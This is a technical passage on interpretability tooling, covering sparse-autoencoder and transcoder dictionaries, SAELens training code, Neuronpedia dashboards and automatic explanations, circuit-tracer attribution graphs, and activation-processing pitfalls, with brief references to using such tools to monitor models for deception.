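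### How good the reconstructions are

Lieberum and colleagues found that residual-stream dictionaries raised the model's prediction loss more than dictionaries for attention or MLP outputs did. This is expected, because later layers receive everything through that stream, while a single MLP's output is only a small part of it. Of the datasets they tried, the dictionaries reconstructed activations best on formulaic mathematics problems and worst on European Parliament proceedings in many languages, possibly because the training text was mostly English. A program that monitored a model in several languages would need to check reconstruction in those languages before relying on a suite.

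McDougall and colleagues found a similar pattern across the three places in Gemma 3. They had a language model write an explanation of each feature and use it to predict where the feature fires. The explanations worked somewhat better for features that fire rarely. An extra penalty on frequent features eliminated all that fired on more than 10% of tokens.

Variance explained can make a dictionary look much better than it is. Many models produce a few enormous values, often at the first token. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that in the middle layers of the models they studied, these values put 70% to 99.9% of the variance along a single direction. A dictionary gets most of the credit for reconstructing that direction, even if it does poorly on everything else. If the direction holds a share $w_1$ of the variance and the dictionary reconstructs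 it almost perfectly, then

$$\frac{\text{unexplained share outside the direction}}{\text{unexplained share overall}} \approx \frac{1}{1 - w_1}$$

Delisle and Tan's own dictionaries for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside the main direction unexplained.

Released dictionaries have a milder form of the problem. In Gemma Scope 2, the share of variance left unexplained outside the main direction was about 2.1 times the overall share, so by the formula roughly half the variance would lie along that direction. A dictionary with 10% of variance unexplained overall would leave about 21% unexplained outside that direction. Other released dictionaries were less affected because of how their developers normalized the activations.

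The same large values can make features hard to reproduce. Delisle and Tan trained dictionaries several times from different random starting points and looked for matching features. In Qwen-2.5-7B, only 6% of the 50 most important features in a TopK dictionary had a match in another run, compared with 32% for JumpReLU and 97% for the older method that penalizes the sum of feature values. In the two Gemma 2 models, 80% and 90% had a match under TopK. These were small dictionaries trained on 5 million tokens, so the percentages may not apply to the big suites.

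Human raters had found TopK and JumpReLU features about equally easy to interpret, so their ratings alone would not have revealed the problem. An alignment program that plans to monitor particular features for signs of deception should first check that those features reappear when someone retrains the dictionary.

### Cross-layer transcoders

An ordinary transcoder approximates the MLP in one layer. When several layers build up the same concept, each layer's transcoder may learn its own feature for it, and an attribution graph then shows a chain of near-duplicates. A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) covers all layers together, and each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. A single feature can therefore replace the chain.

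The drawback of a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) is its size. In a model with 26 layers, such as Gemma 3 1B, a first-layer feature needs 26 decoder vectors and a last-layer feature needs one. A CLT for that model has 351 blocks of decoder weights, one for each pair of layers a feature can read from and write to, while 26 separate transcoders have 26. McDougall and colleagues reduced the computation needed for training by starting from dictionaries already trained on single layers, but they released CLTs only for the 270M and 1B models. On a prompt they tried with the 1B chat model, the CLT's graph needed fewer features than the ordinary transcoders' graph to account for the same share of the influence on the output.

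For the larger models, Google offers two cheaper substitutes. Skip transcoders add a linear shortcut from the MLP's input to its output:

$$\hat{y} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}} + W_{\text{skip}}\,x$$

The shortcut handles the simple part of the MLP's computation, so the features can represent the rest. Crosscoders reconstruct activations at several layers with one shared set of features. Google's crosscoders cover four layers of each model, spaced from 25% to 85% of the way through. A program that wanted full cross-layer graphs for a 27B model would have to train its own cross-layer transcoder (CLT).

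### How long new models wait

Individuals and small companies have often released dictionaries for new models before the suites included them, but usually with much less coverage. Goodfire, an interpretability company, published one dictionary for layer 50 of Llama 3.3 70B and one for layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B. qresearch's *SAEs* collection covers one layer each of the 8B and 70B models that DeepSeek derived from Llama. Researchers can use a single-layer dictionary to look for a concept at that layer, but not to follow it through the model.

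The only dictionaries on Neuronpedia specifically for Gemma 4 are by David Chanin, one of SAELens's authors. He also trained one for the Allen Institute for AI's Olmo 3 7B, and Bartosz Cywinski trained one for the 32B version. Andy Arditi provided the dictionaries for gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model.

The table uses the earliest firm date for each release. Where a date is marked "by", the dictionaries were on Neuronpedia by then but may have come out earlier, so the delay is an upper limit.

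| Model | Model released | Dictionaries released | Delay | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | June 2024 | July 2024 | 1 month | Full suite, Google |
| Llama 3.1 8B | July 2024 | October 2024 | 3 months | Full suite, OpenMOSS |
| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2024 | January 2025 | 1 month | One layer, Goodfire |
| Gemma 3 | March 2025 | December 2025 | 9 months | Full suite, Google |
| Qwen3 | April 2025 | May 2026 | 13 months | Residual stream, Alibaba |
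| gpt-oss-20b | August 2025 | By November 2025 | Up to 3 months | Individual release |
| Olmo 3 | November 2025 | By October 2026 | Up to 11 months | Individual releases |
| Qwen3.5 | February 2026 | May 2026 | 3 months | Residual stream, Alibaba |
| Gemma 4 | April 2026 | By October 2026 | Up to 6 months | Individual release |

The delays show no steady trend. Google released dictionaries one month after Gemma 2 and nine months after Gemma 3, while Alibaba released dictionaries for Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 together. A dictionary may not be browsable until later still. Neuronpedia's *The Residual Stream* blog announced Goodfire's dictionary for Llama 3.3 70B in November 2025, about ten months after Goodfire released it.

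Some researchers trained their own dictionaries in the meantime. *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models* (2026) used its own dictionaries for Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-0.6B four months before Qwen-Scope appeared. Qwen-Scope covered neither size.

A nine-month wait for dictionaries would take up much of an emergency program that had only a year or two. Most of that wait is probably avoidable, because one wide dictionary takes about a day to train and a program with enough chips could train many at once. The simplest solution is for a model's developer to train the dictionaries before releasing the model, as Google did with Gemma 2 2B, which came out on the same day as Gemma Scope.

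### The largest models covered

Gemma 3 27B has the most complete suite of dictionaries of any large model. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B has more parameters and a dictionary at every layer, but its dictionaries cover only the residual stream. The largest model with a dictionary on Neuronpedia is Llama 3.3 70B, whose dictionary comes from Goodfire.

Goodfire has published a dictionary for one layer of DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters and appears to be the largest open-weight model with a dictionary that anyone can download. Goodfire has also trained a dictionary for Kimi K2, which has about a trillion parameters, but neither the five suites nor Neuronpedia includes a dictionary for a model of that size.

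### Whether a base model's dictionary works on the chat version

Most of the dictionaries in Gemma Scope, Llama Scope and Qwen-Scope are for base models, which are trained to predict text. Alignment researchers mainly want to study chat versions, which developers produce by training base models further to follow instructions. A chat version has the same number of layers and the same width as its base model, so a dictionary for one will run on the other.

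A 2024 experiment tested this in both directions on Mistral 7B, an open-weight model. It used dictionaries of about 131,000 features for the residual stream halfway through the model and excluded activations with extreme values.

| Dictionary trained on | Applied to | Rise in prediction loss | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Base | 0.12 | 68.1% |
| Chat | Base | 0.28 | 52.6% |
| Chat | Chat | 0.08 | 69.2% |
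| Base | Chat | 0.10 | 60.9% |

The base dictionary worked almost as well on the chat model as the chat model's own dictionary, measured by prediction loss. The base dictionary raised the loss by 0.10 and the chat dictionary raised it by 0.08, which means the probability the model gave to the correct next token fell by about 10% and 8% on average. The gap was wider for variance explained, at 61% against 69%. The chat dictionary did considerably worse on the base model.

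Lieberum and colleagues found the same pattern in Gemma 2 9B. They generated 1,024 responses with the chat model and reconstructed its activations with dictionaries trained on the base model and dictionaries trained on the chat model. The base dictionaries raised the loss only slightly more than the chat ones, but they left noticeably more variance unexplained. They suggest that chat training mostly changes how strongly the model uses its existing features and adds some new ones that have little effect on predicting the next token.

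If that is right, low prediction loss could give an alignment program false confidence. A model's tendency to refuse requests or keep up a persona comes largely from chat training, so a base dictionary may miss the features behind it. For Gemma Scope 2, McDougall and colleagues trained the base dictionaries further on the chat models' own responses to users' questions. This preserves the link between the two sets of features and takes less training than starting again.

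Transfer sometimes fails badly. In the 2024 experiment, dictionaries could not reconstruct the other version's extreme activations, such as those at the start marker. These made up less than 1% of the total, but the errors spread to later computations. Transfer also failed for the first-generation Gemma 2B, whose base and chat weights were unusually far apart. *Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) transfer across base and finetuned language models?* similarly found that dictionaries mostly transferred to other fine-tuned versions of Mistral 7B but not of Gemma 2B. A program should test an existing dictionary on each new fine-tune, which it could do in an afternoon.

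### Whether an old dictionary works on a new model

Reusing an old dictionary on a new generation of models is much harder, because the developer usually trains the new models from scratch. Often the width is different and the old dictionary won't run at all. It might be worse if the width matches. Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B both have a residual stream of 4,096 numbers, so a dictionary for one would accept activations from the other without an error. But the feature values would probably be meaningless, because there is no reason to expect two separately trained models to use the same directions for the same concepts.

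It may be possible to translate between the two. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, learned simple maps between the residual streams of models of different sizes. Suppose model A has a dictionary and model B doesn't. One map turns B's activations into approximations of A's, and another goes back:

$$x_A \approx P\,x_B + p, \qquad x_B \approx Q\,x_A + q$$

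A researcher could convert each activation from B, run A's dictionary on it and convert the reconstruction back. Chen and colleagues point out that these steps collapse into a single new dictionary for B, because the maps only multiply and add:

$$W'_{\text{enc}} = W_{\text{enc}}P, \quad b'_{\text{enc}} = W_{\text{enc}}\,p + b_{\text{enc}}, \quad W'_{\text{dec}} = Q\,W_{\text{dec}}, \quad b'_{\text{dec}} = Q\,b_{\text{dec}} + q$$

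The new dictionary has the same number of features as the old one, and each feature keeps its old label as a first guess. It can't contain features for anything that only model B represents, so it works better as a starting point than as a finished dictionary. Chen and colleagues report that starting from a smaller model's converted dictionary can halve the compute needed to train a dictionary for a larger model.

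Learning the maps requires activations from both models on the same text, matched token by token. Matching is straightforward when the models share a tokenizer and harder when a new generation changes it. Even if the method works across generations, a team would still have to collect activations from the new model and check that the old labels fit.

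## How does a researcher train, load and inspect a dictionary?

Gemma Scope's residual-stream dictionary for layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B is a convenient one to follow through SAELens and Neuronpedia.

### Training in SAELens

Google trained that dictionary with its own software. To train a similar one in SAELens, a researcher writes a configuration and passes it to a training runner:

```python
from sae_lens import (
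    JumpReLUTrainingSAEConfig,
    LanguageModelSAERunnerConfig,
    LanguageModelSAETrainingRunner,
)

cfg = LanguageModelSAERunnerConfig(
    model_name="gemma-2-2b",
    hook_name="blocks.12.hook_resid_post",
    dataset_path="monology/pile-uncopyrighted",
    streaming=True,
    context_size=1024,
    store_batch_size_prompts=4,
    train_batch_size_tokens=4096,
    training_tokens=4_000_000_000,
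    sae=JumpReLUTrainingSAEConfig(
        d_in=2304,
        d_sae=16_384,
        l0_coefficient=5.0,
        normalize_activations="expected_average_only_in",
    ),
)
sae = LanguageModelSAETrainingRunner(cfg).run()
```

The outer settings determine where the activations come from. `hook_resid_post` is TransformerLens' older name for the residual stream leaving a layer, which TransformerBridge calls `hook_out`. The inner `sae` settings give the dictionary 2,304 inputs and 16,384 features, and set the penalty for each active feature, which is the $\lambda$ in the training loss.

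A component called the activation store runs the language model on a few texts at a time, collects the activations at the hook point and passes them to the dictionary's training loop. It also mixes activations from different texts, because those from neighboring tokens in one text are similar and would make a poor sample. In this configuration, four texts of 1,024 tokens supply one batch of 4,096 activations, and the run takes about 977,000 batches.

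SAELens can also save the activations to disk for reuse, as Google did for Gemma Scope. For this configuration, the activations would take about 37 terabytes at four bytes per number, so saving them is more practical for short runs and small models.

According to SAELens' *Training Sparse Autoencoders*, a researcher can usually train a decent dictionary for a real language model within hours on one A100, a data-center GPU from 2020. JumpReLU dictionaries need more data than some other types, at least 2 billion tokens and ideally 4 billion with the default settings. The developers warn that training often goes badly in bfloat16, a compact number format, and they aren't sure why.

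SAELens saves BatchTopK dictionaries as JumpReLU ones, which use a fixed activation threshold. During BatchTopK training, whether a feature stays active at one token depends on the other tokens in the batch. Without a fixed threshold after training, a feature could appear or disappear depending on which texts the researcher processed together.

### Version 6 and what came after

piwheels' *sae-lens*, a list of the library's releases, dates version 6.0.0 to 14 July 2025. Before then, a single configuration held the options for every type of dictionary, so someone training a TopK dictionary also had to look through settings that only JumpReLU used. Version 6 gave each type its own class with its own options, which makes it easier to add new types. It also detached dictionary training from the language-model code, so the same trainer can now use activations from a vision model.

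The SAELens redesign broke old training scripts. It removed many options, some redundant, and changed several defaults. For example, the default JumpReLU bandwidth, which affects how readily the thresholds change during training, went from 0.001 to 0.05. A team that updates an old script but relies on the defaults could therefore get a different dictionary. To reproduce earlier work, a team should install the version the original researchers used. Code that only loads dictionaries still worked, but with a warning.

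SAELens released version 6.20.1 on 28 October 2025 (*Releases*, 2025) and was still on version 6 in April 2026. In January 2026, Chanin, Hanna and colleagues announced tools for training on synthetic data and a new dictionary type called matching pursuit (*Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight*, 2026). A matching pursuit dictionary selects its active features one at a time, each time taking the feature that best fits what the earlier ones left unexplained.

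The main addition in 2026 was SynthSAEBench, a test that uses artificial activations built from about 16,000 features. Researchers know what these features are and when each is active, so they can count how many a dictionary found. They can't do this for a real language model, because nobody knows its true features. *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) reports results for five types of dictionary, and Chanin has also had Claude use the test to try to improve dictionaries without supervision. A good score is encouraging but doesn't guarantee success on a real model, because the artificial activations are sums of sparse features and real ones may not be.

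### Loading a released dictionary

Most users never train a dictionary. They load one by giving a release name, which identifies a collection, and an identifier for one dictionary in it:

```python
from sae_lens import SAE

collection = "gemma-scope-2b-pt-res-canonical"
dictionary = "layer_12/width_16k/canonical"

sae = SAE.from_pretrained(release=collection, sae_id=dictionary)
features = sae.encode(activations)
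rebuilt = sae.decode(features)
```

`canonical` selects a standard one of the several sparsity levels Google released. The release name is the repository's name, and the identifier is a path inside the repository, for a dictionary someone trained in SAELens and uploaded to Hugging Face.

Other groups' files may use different names for the weights, store them with rows and columns swapped, or record the settings differently. SAELens uses short functions called loaders to convert each group's format to its own. If no loader exists, users can write one and are asked to contribute it to the library. To add temporal SAEs in October 2025, for example, contributors renamed the weights to match SAELens, converted the files to a standard format and fixed a weight matrix that the code had failed to set up.

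### What a feature dashboard shows

`encode` returns a list of 16,384 numbers for each token, most of them zero, and identifies each feature only by its position in the list. Neuronpedia has a dashboard page for every feature to help researchers work out what the feature represents. The dashboard shows the texts that activate the feature most strongly, the output tokens it promotes, and its activation density (the share of sampled tokens on which it fires).

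To find the promoted tokens, Neuronpedia's dashboards use the feature's decoder direction $d$ and the matrix $W_U$ that turns the model's final vector into token scores:

$$\text{effect on token scores} = W_U\,d$$

For one feature in a Gemma Scope dictionary at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, the top promoted tokens on Neuronpedia are "densities", "density" and "Density", with values of about 1.4 to 1.5. The feature evidently relates to density. But the calculation skips the later layers, and the model has 26, so a feature in the middle may have quite different effects by the final layer. Promoted tokens are usually more informative for features in the last few layers.

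The top texts can also mislead because they show only the strongest activations. A feature might fire strongly on physics texts and weakly on many unrelated ones. *circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) describes a common remedy of dividing the activations into bands by strength and showing random examples from each. On Neuronpedia, researchers can also type in their own text and see where the feature fires.

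Rare features are the hardest to check. The dashboards for the layer-12 dictionary come from 36,864 texts of 128 tokens each, or about 4.7 million tokens. Neuronpedia gives a density of 0.006% for one feature about documentation links, and a feature that rare would fire on only about 280 tokens in this sample. Some dashboards for Gemma 3 27B come from about 122 million tokens, but Neuronpedia still lists a feature there with no known activations and a density that rounds to zero. An alignment program looking for features linked to rare behavior, such as sabotage, would probably need to build dashboards from texts chosen to provoke that behavior.

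### Automatic explanations

Nobody can read millions of dashboards, so Neuronpedia has language models write a short explanation for each feature. In its older method, Neuronpedia gives a model some texts, with a number for how strongly the feature fires on each token, and asks it what the feature represents.

Lin (2025), in *Circuit Tracer + New Auto-Interp Method*, found that the old method of labeling features often fails for those that mainly predict the next token. For example, the digit 8 always follows the strongest activations of feature 14110 in one layer-20 transcoder for Gemma 2 2B, but the old method labeled the feature "citation numbers", even with Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the explainer model. Lin's newer method gives the explainer separate lists of the tokens where the feature fires most strongly, the tokens that follow them, and the tokens the feature promotes. The new method labeled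 feature 14110 "say 8". For feature 5943 in layer 21, the old explanation was a mixture of places, politics and code, and the new one was "cities".

Lin notes that the new method may miss subtler patterns across longer texts, because it often uses lists of tokens without their full context. A simpler failure appears on Neuronpedia, where the explanation for one transcoder feature in Gemma 3 27B is just the explaining model's working notes.

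According to Neuronpedia's *SAE Features*, a language model also gives some explanations a score of up to 100. Usually, a second model is given only the explanation and predicts how strongly the feature fires on each token of a text. The score is higher when the predictions are closer to the real activations. This tests whether the explanation describes when the feature fires, but it is weak evidence about the feature's effect on the model. The label "say 8" may therefore get a low score even though it is right.

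The nonprofit research group EleutherAI studied automatic explanations on a large scale in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. Its researchers had language models explain features from dictionaries of various sizes and types for two open-weight models, and compared five new methods of scoring the explanations. One method, intervention scoring, changes a feature and tests whether people can make sense of the effects, which addresses the gap in the usual approach. EleutherAI found that the explanations were similar to human-written ones, and that open-weight models explained features reasonably well but somewhat worse than Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

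An explanation that resembles a human's can still be wrong, because humans can misread features too. In Neuronpedia's early game, players submitted over 10,000 explanations of neurons, and Lin reports that half of them scored higher than GPT-4's. The neurons came from a small, old model, and players may have kept trying until they beat the score, so the result doesn't show that people are better at explaining neurons. But it suggests that a first automatic explanation can often be improved.

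Cost is no longer much of an obstacle to explaining features. EleutherAI estimated that explaining 1.5 million GPT-2 features would cost $1,300 with Llama 3.1 or $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods. At the same prices per feature, 50 million features would cost about $43,000 or $283,000. An emergency program could easily afford to have several models explain every feature and have people check the features on which the models disagreed. It should still use the explanations only to find candidate features, and test any feature that matters by intervening on it.

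### Steering, search and bulk data

Neuronpedia lets users intervene on a model by steering it. The user picks a feature or supplies a vector, sets its strength, and compares the model's normal output with the steered output. Steering works with chat and reasoning models, and users can fix the random seed so that the difference isn't due to chance.

A researcher can search for features by entering a phrase such as "telling a lie", which returns features whose explanations have a similar meaning, or by entering a text, which returns the features that fire most strongly on it. The first method depends on the explanations being right, while the second can find a mislabeled feature if the researcher has a text that activates it.

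In October 2026, Neuronpedia offered more than five terabytes of data and search over 50 million features. The search figure may be out of date or cover only part of the database, because Lin had already counted over 60 million features and similar items in March 2025, and Chanin and colleagues put Gemma Scope 2's contribution at more than 64 million. Neuronpedia also has pages for 8.6 million ordinary MLP neurons in ten models, and it has newer tools that don't use feature dictionaries, such as the Jacobian lens and natural language autoencoders.

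Researchers can also use every feature of the site through an API, which lets their own programs send requests. Users made a record 100,000 API calls in a day in mid-2025. Neuronpedia limits how much each user can request, but has raised the limit for some researchers who asked. Bulk exports, which avoid the limit, contain the activations, explanations and metadata behind the dashboards. A team can load them into its own copy of Neuronpedia, together with private dictionaries. A large program would probably run its own copy from the start, because hundreds of researchers and their AI agents could easily overload the public site.

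### How circuit-tracer builds an attribution graph

A dashboard shows one feature at a time, but many questions about a model concern how features work together. circuit-tracer is a free library for finding these connections. Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski wrote it in the Anthropic Fellows program, with mentors from Anthropic, and released it in May 2025. Decode Research, the organization behind Neuronpedia and SAELens, built the web version.

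circuit-tracer uses transcoders instead of SAEs because a transcoder imitates a step of the model's computation. Transcoder features may also be easier to understand. Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, trained both on the same model and data and found the transcoder features significantly more interpretable.

The library starts by replacing each MLP's output with the transcoder's prediction plus an error term, which is the difference between the real output and the prediction. Because of the error terms, the replacement model gives exactly the same answer as the original on that prompt. The library then holds the attention patterns and normalization factors at the values they had on the prompt. With these fixed, the input to each feature is a plain sum of contributions from earlier features, tokens and errors, plus a constant.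 Attention adds one factor, the matrix $J_{s \to t}$, to the direct-path formula for an earlier feature $s$'s contribution to a later feature $t$:

$$A_{s \to t} = z_s\; e_t^{\top} J_{s \to t}\, d_s$$

where $z_s$ is the earlier feature's activation, $d_s$ is its decoder vector and $e_t$ is the later feature's encoder vector. The matrix describes how the residual stream and the fixed attention heads carry a vector from one feature to the other. One backward pass from the later feature gives the contributions of everything before it, so the library doesn't need a separate run for each pair.

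Repeating this for every active feature gives a graph that is too dense to read. To simplify it, circuit-tracer estimates how much each node influences the output. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a feature for Texas supplies 50% of the input to the output "Austin", and the token "Dallas" supplies 40% of the input to the Texas feature. Along this path, "Dallas" has an influence of $0.5 \times 0.4 = 0.2$. The library adds up these products over all paths, keeps enough of the most influential nodes to account for a chosen share of the total, and then does the same for the connections.

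The *circuit-tracer* package on PyPI, Python's public software index, lists default shares of 80% for nodes and 98% for connections, and a limit of 7,500 features. It has the library's name but comes from an outside developer's copy of the code, so a security-conscious program should install circuit-tracer from Decode Research's own repository.

At first the library worked only with models that TransformerLens had reimplemented. Version 0.3.1, announced in January 2026, added an nnsight option that works with any Hugging Face language model if the user supplies a table of module names and has suitable transcoders. This option is slower and needs more memory.

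### The Dallas graph

The best-known example uses the prompt "Fact: The capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Gemma 2 2B correctly completes with "Austin". The model might first identify Texas and then recall its capital, or it might have memorized a direct link between Dallas and Austin.

Hanna and colleagues computed a graph for this prompt with a cross-layer transcoder of 2.5 million features. They read the feature dashboards and sorted the important features into groups by hand. One group represented Texas, although the prompt never mentions it. In the version of the graph they shared on Neuronpedia, the Texas group has six features between layers 4 and 20, all at the token "Dallas". Another group, at the last token, promotes capital cities as the model's next word and includes feature 5943 in layer 21, which Lin's method labeled "cities".

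A graph like this is a hypothesis about the original model, so Hanna and colleagues tested it with an intervention. They graphed a second prompt, about Oakland, and found features for California. Then they went back to the Dallas prompt, multiplied the Texas features by −4 and set the California features to ten times their original value. They limited the changes to layers 16 to 21.

| Next token | Probability before | Probability after |
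|---|---|---|
| Austin | 44.1% | 8.7% |
| Sacramento | Below 3.6% | 30.3% |

The published chart gives these probabilities for a slightly different wording, "Fact: The state containing Dallas has its capital in". Sacramento wasn't among the five most likely tokens before the change, so its probability must have been below the fifth token's 3.6%.

This is good evidence that the model represents the state internally and that its choice of capital depends on that representation. A direct link from Dallas to Austin wouldn't explain why adding California produces Sacramento. But the intervention used values well outside the features' normal range, so it shows that the features can change the answer more clearly than it shows how much they affect it on an ordinary run. Earlier work at Anthropic had also found this two-step pattern in other models, so Hanna and colleagues knew what to look for,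 which a program investigating possible deception wouldn't.

In a second example, a strong intervention may have had a side effect. Given the Spanish prompt "Hecho: Michael Jordan juega al" ("Fact: Michael Jordan plays"), Gemma 2 2B continues in Spanish with "baloncesto en la NBA". When Hanna and colleagues set the Spanish features to −2 times their original value, the model continued with "basket for the Boston Celtics". The language changed as expected, but Jordan never played for the Celtics. The error could be due to chance, because the text was sampled, or the intervention could have disrupted more than the language.

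Attribution graphs also leave out some of the computation, which Neuronpedia measures with two scores. The replacement score is the share of influence from the prompt to the output that travels entirely through features rather than error terms. The completeness score is the share of the inputs to the graph's nodes that features and tokens explain, with more weight on influential nodes. *automated circuit interpretation via probe prompting* replaced the manual grouping with an automatic method and tested it on two graphs about capitals in Gemma 2 2B. The simplified graphs averaged 0.53 for replacement and 0.83 for completeness. They therefore left nearly half of the influence on the output unexplained, even for short factual prompts on a small model.

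Circuit-tracer also can't explain attention patterns, because it holds them fixed. The Dallas graph can show that information about Texas moved from "Dallas" to the last token, but not why the last token attended to "Dallas". OpenMOSS has developed graphs that also break attention into sparse features and show which features caused one position to attend to another. Lin and colleagues added these graphs to Neuronpedia in April 2026, for Qwen3-1.7B only.

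## Do the parts fit together and give the same answers?

A dictionary can run without raising an error on activations from the wrong model, the wrong layer, or a library that has rearranged the model's weights. Connecting the tools is therefore easier than making sure they produce the same numbers.

### What has to match

A dictionary needs activations from the right version of the model, since dictionaries for base models work only partly on chat models, and from the right place in that model. It is easy to get the place wrong because layers can be numbered in different ways. The residual stream leaving one layer is the same as the stream entering the next, and Hugging Face's list of hidden states begins with the embedding, so the output of layer 8 is entry 9. Careful releases state their numbering convention, as in Hugging Face's *OLMo-3-7B-Think Sparse Autoencoders*, which describes a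 set of dictionaries for one of the Olmo 3 models. It specifies how its layer numbers correspond to that list and that the dictionaries take unscaled activations.

Scaling matters because many developers multiply activations by a constant before training. A common choice makes the average length of the vectors equal to $\sqrt{n}$, which is 48 for the 2,304 numbers of Gemma 2 2B. Suppose the raw vectors had an average length of 240, an invented figure. The constant $c$ would be 0.2, and a researcher who left it out would give the dictionary inputs five times too large, so many features that should be silent would fire. The developer can prevent this by building the constant into the released weights:

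$$W'_{\text{enc}} = c\,W_{\text{enc}}, \qquad W'_{\text{dec}} = W_{\text{dec}}/c, \qquad b'_{\text{dec}} = b_{\text{dec}}/c$$

The dictionary then takes raw activations and returns raw reconstructions.

The first token often has very large activations, which can distort averages. Researchers also need to know whether the training texts began with a start marker. Adding one shifts every position and gives later tokens another token to attend to, so it changes activations throughout the text. SAELens has settings for the marker and for scaling.

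Numerical precision usually matters less. Rounding changes each number slightly, so only features close to their thresholds switch on or off. Mixtures of experts are more sensitive because they send each token to the experts with the highest scores, and a tiny error can change which experts those are. TransformerLens' *Special Cases* reports that the logits of Mixtral, a mixture-of-experts model, had errors with a standard deviation of about 0.002 in half precision. These errors are small on average, but a token that went to a different expert could have a much larger one.

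### Folding and centering

Older versions of TransformerLens rewrote a model's weights when loading it to make the model easier to analyze. The rewritten model makes the same predictions, but some of its internal values differ.

One of these changes concerns layer normalization (LayerNorm), which GPT-2 applies before each attention part and each MLP. It subtracts the mean of the vector's coordinates and divides by their standard deviation, which gives $\hat{x}$. It then multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain $\gamma$ and adds a learned bias $\beta$. The next part of the model multiplies the result by a matrix $W$ and adds its own bias $b$. Folding moves the gain and bias into that next step:

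$$W(\gamma \odot \hat{x} + \beta) + b = (W\,\text{diag}\,\gamma)\,\hat{x} + (W\beta + b)$$

Here $\odot$ means multiplying coordinate by coordinate, and $\text{diag}\,\gamma$ is the matrix with $\gamma$ on its diagonal. Both sides give the same output, but the vector entering the next part is now $\hat{x}$ instead of $\gamma \odot \hat{x} + \beta$. If $\hat{x}$ is $(1.22, -1.22, 0)$, $\gamma$ is $(2, 1, 1)$ and $\beta$ is zero, an MLP receives $(2.45, -1.22, 0)$ before folding and $(1.22, -1.22, 0)$ after it. Folding can therefore affect a transcoder that reads the normalized vector, but not a residual-stream SAE, because the residual stream doesn't change.

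Centering does change the residual stream. Every LayerNorm begins by subtracting the mean, so no later layer can make use of it. TransformerLens therefore removed the mean from everything the model writes to the stream. If the contributions to the stream are $a_1, a_2, \ldots$, and $\bar{a}_i$ is the mean of the coordinates of $a_i$, then

$$\sum_i (a_i - \bar{a}_i\mathbf{1}) = x - \bar{x}\,\mathbf{1}$$

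where $\mathbf{1}$ is a vector of ones. The whole stream loses its mean, and nothing else about it changes.

Take a stream with three coordinates and the activation $(3, 1, 2)$. Its mean is 2, so centering turns it into $(1, -1, 0)$. LayerNorm gives $(1.22, -1.22, 0)$ for both, and the model's predictions stay the same. A dictionary reads the stream without LayerNorm, though. For a feature with encoder row $(1, 1, 0)$ and bias $-2$:

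$$\text{ReLU}(3 + 1 - 2) = 2, \qquad \text{ReLU}(1 - 1 - 2) = 0$$

The feature fires on the original activation but not on the centered one. A researcher who saw only the second result might conclude that the model doesn't represent the concept.

Centering is valid only for models with LayerNorm, such as GPT-2, Pythia and OPT. Llama, Gemma and Qwen models use RMSNorm, which divides by the root mean square and doesn't subtract the mean. RMSNorm turns $(3, 1, 2)$ into $(1.39, 0.46, 0.93)$ but turns the centered version, $(1, -1, 0)$, into $(1.22, -1.22, 0)$, so centering would change what these models predict. TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.weight_processing module* tells developers to switch off centering and the folding of biases when they fold RMSNorm. The five large dictionary suites all cover RMSNorm models, so centering is mainly a problem for older dictionaries for GPT-2 and similar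 models. Folding the gain still works with RMSNorm and can still cause a transcoder for Gemma or Llama to receive the wrong vector.

The old default processing also moved the biases on attention heads' value vectors into one bias for the whole layer. Because attention weights add up to 1, each value bias adds the same amount at every token, so moving it changes that head's output by exactly the bias and leaves the layer's total output the same. Neuronpedia hosts a dictionary of 24,576 features that takes the separate head outputs at layer 9 of GPT-2 Small as input, so its feature values depend on whether someone has moved the biases.

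### Why optional processing matters

TransformerLens 3.0 doesn't process model weights unless the user asks it to. TransformerLens describes this as the biggest change in behavior for people moving to the new class. They can get the old values by calling `enable_compatibility_mode()` after loading the model.

The new default suits most dictionaries. According to SAELens' *Usage Guide*, most SAEs were trained on raw activations, and the old default processing "may break your SAE". SAELens' *Training SAEs* also says it's often best to turn off centering during training.

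A GPT-2 dictionary whose developer kept the old defaults now has the opposite problem, because TransformerBridge gives it uncentered activations. For a residual-stream dictionary, the researcher can fix this by subtracting the mean from each activation before encoding it. The researcher can't recover uncentered activations from centered ones, because centering discards the mean.

Some older analysis code gives correct results only with processed weights. In direct logit attribution, a researcher multiplies one component's output by the matrix that produces token scores, to see how much the component raised the score of a particular token. With folding, that matrix already includes the gain of the final normalization. If the researcher moves the script to TransformerBridge without turning on compatibility mode, the calculation omits the gain. At a coordinate where the gain is 2, the script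 counts only half of the component's contribution, and Python raises no error. TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Compatibility Mode* warns that raw weights give wrong attributions in this kind of analysis.

Compatibility mode also overwrites the model's weights, and the only way to restore them is to reload the model. A team that wanted to run both attribution code and a raw-activation dictionary on GPT-2 would do best to load two copies. The option `no_processing=True` provides the old hook names with the original weights.

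### Hook names

Three naming schemes for the same vectors are in common use:

| Vector in layer 8 | TransformerLens, legacy | TransformerLens, canonical | nnterp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream entering | `blocks.8.hook_resid_pre` | `blocks.8.hook_in` | `layers_input[8]` |
| Residual stream leaving | `blocks.8.hook_resid_post` | `blocks.8.hook_out` | `layers_output[8]` |
| Attention output | `blocks.8.hook_attn_out` | `blocks.8.attn.hook_out` | `attentions_output[8]` |
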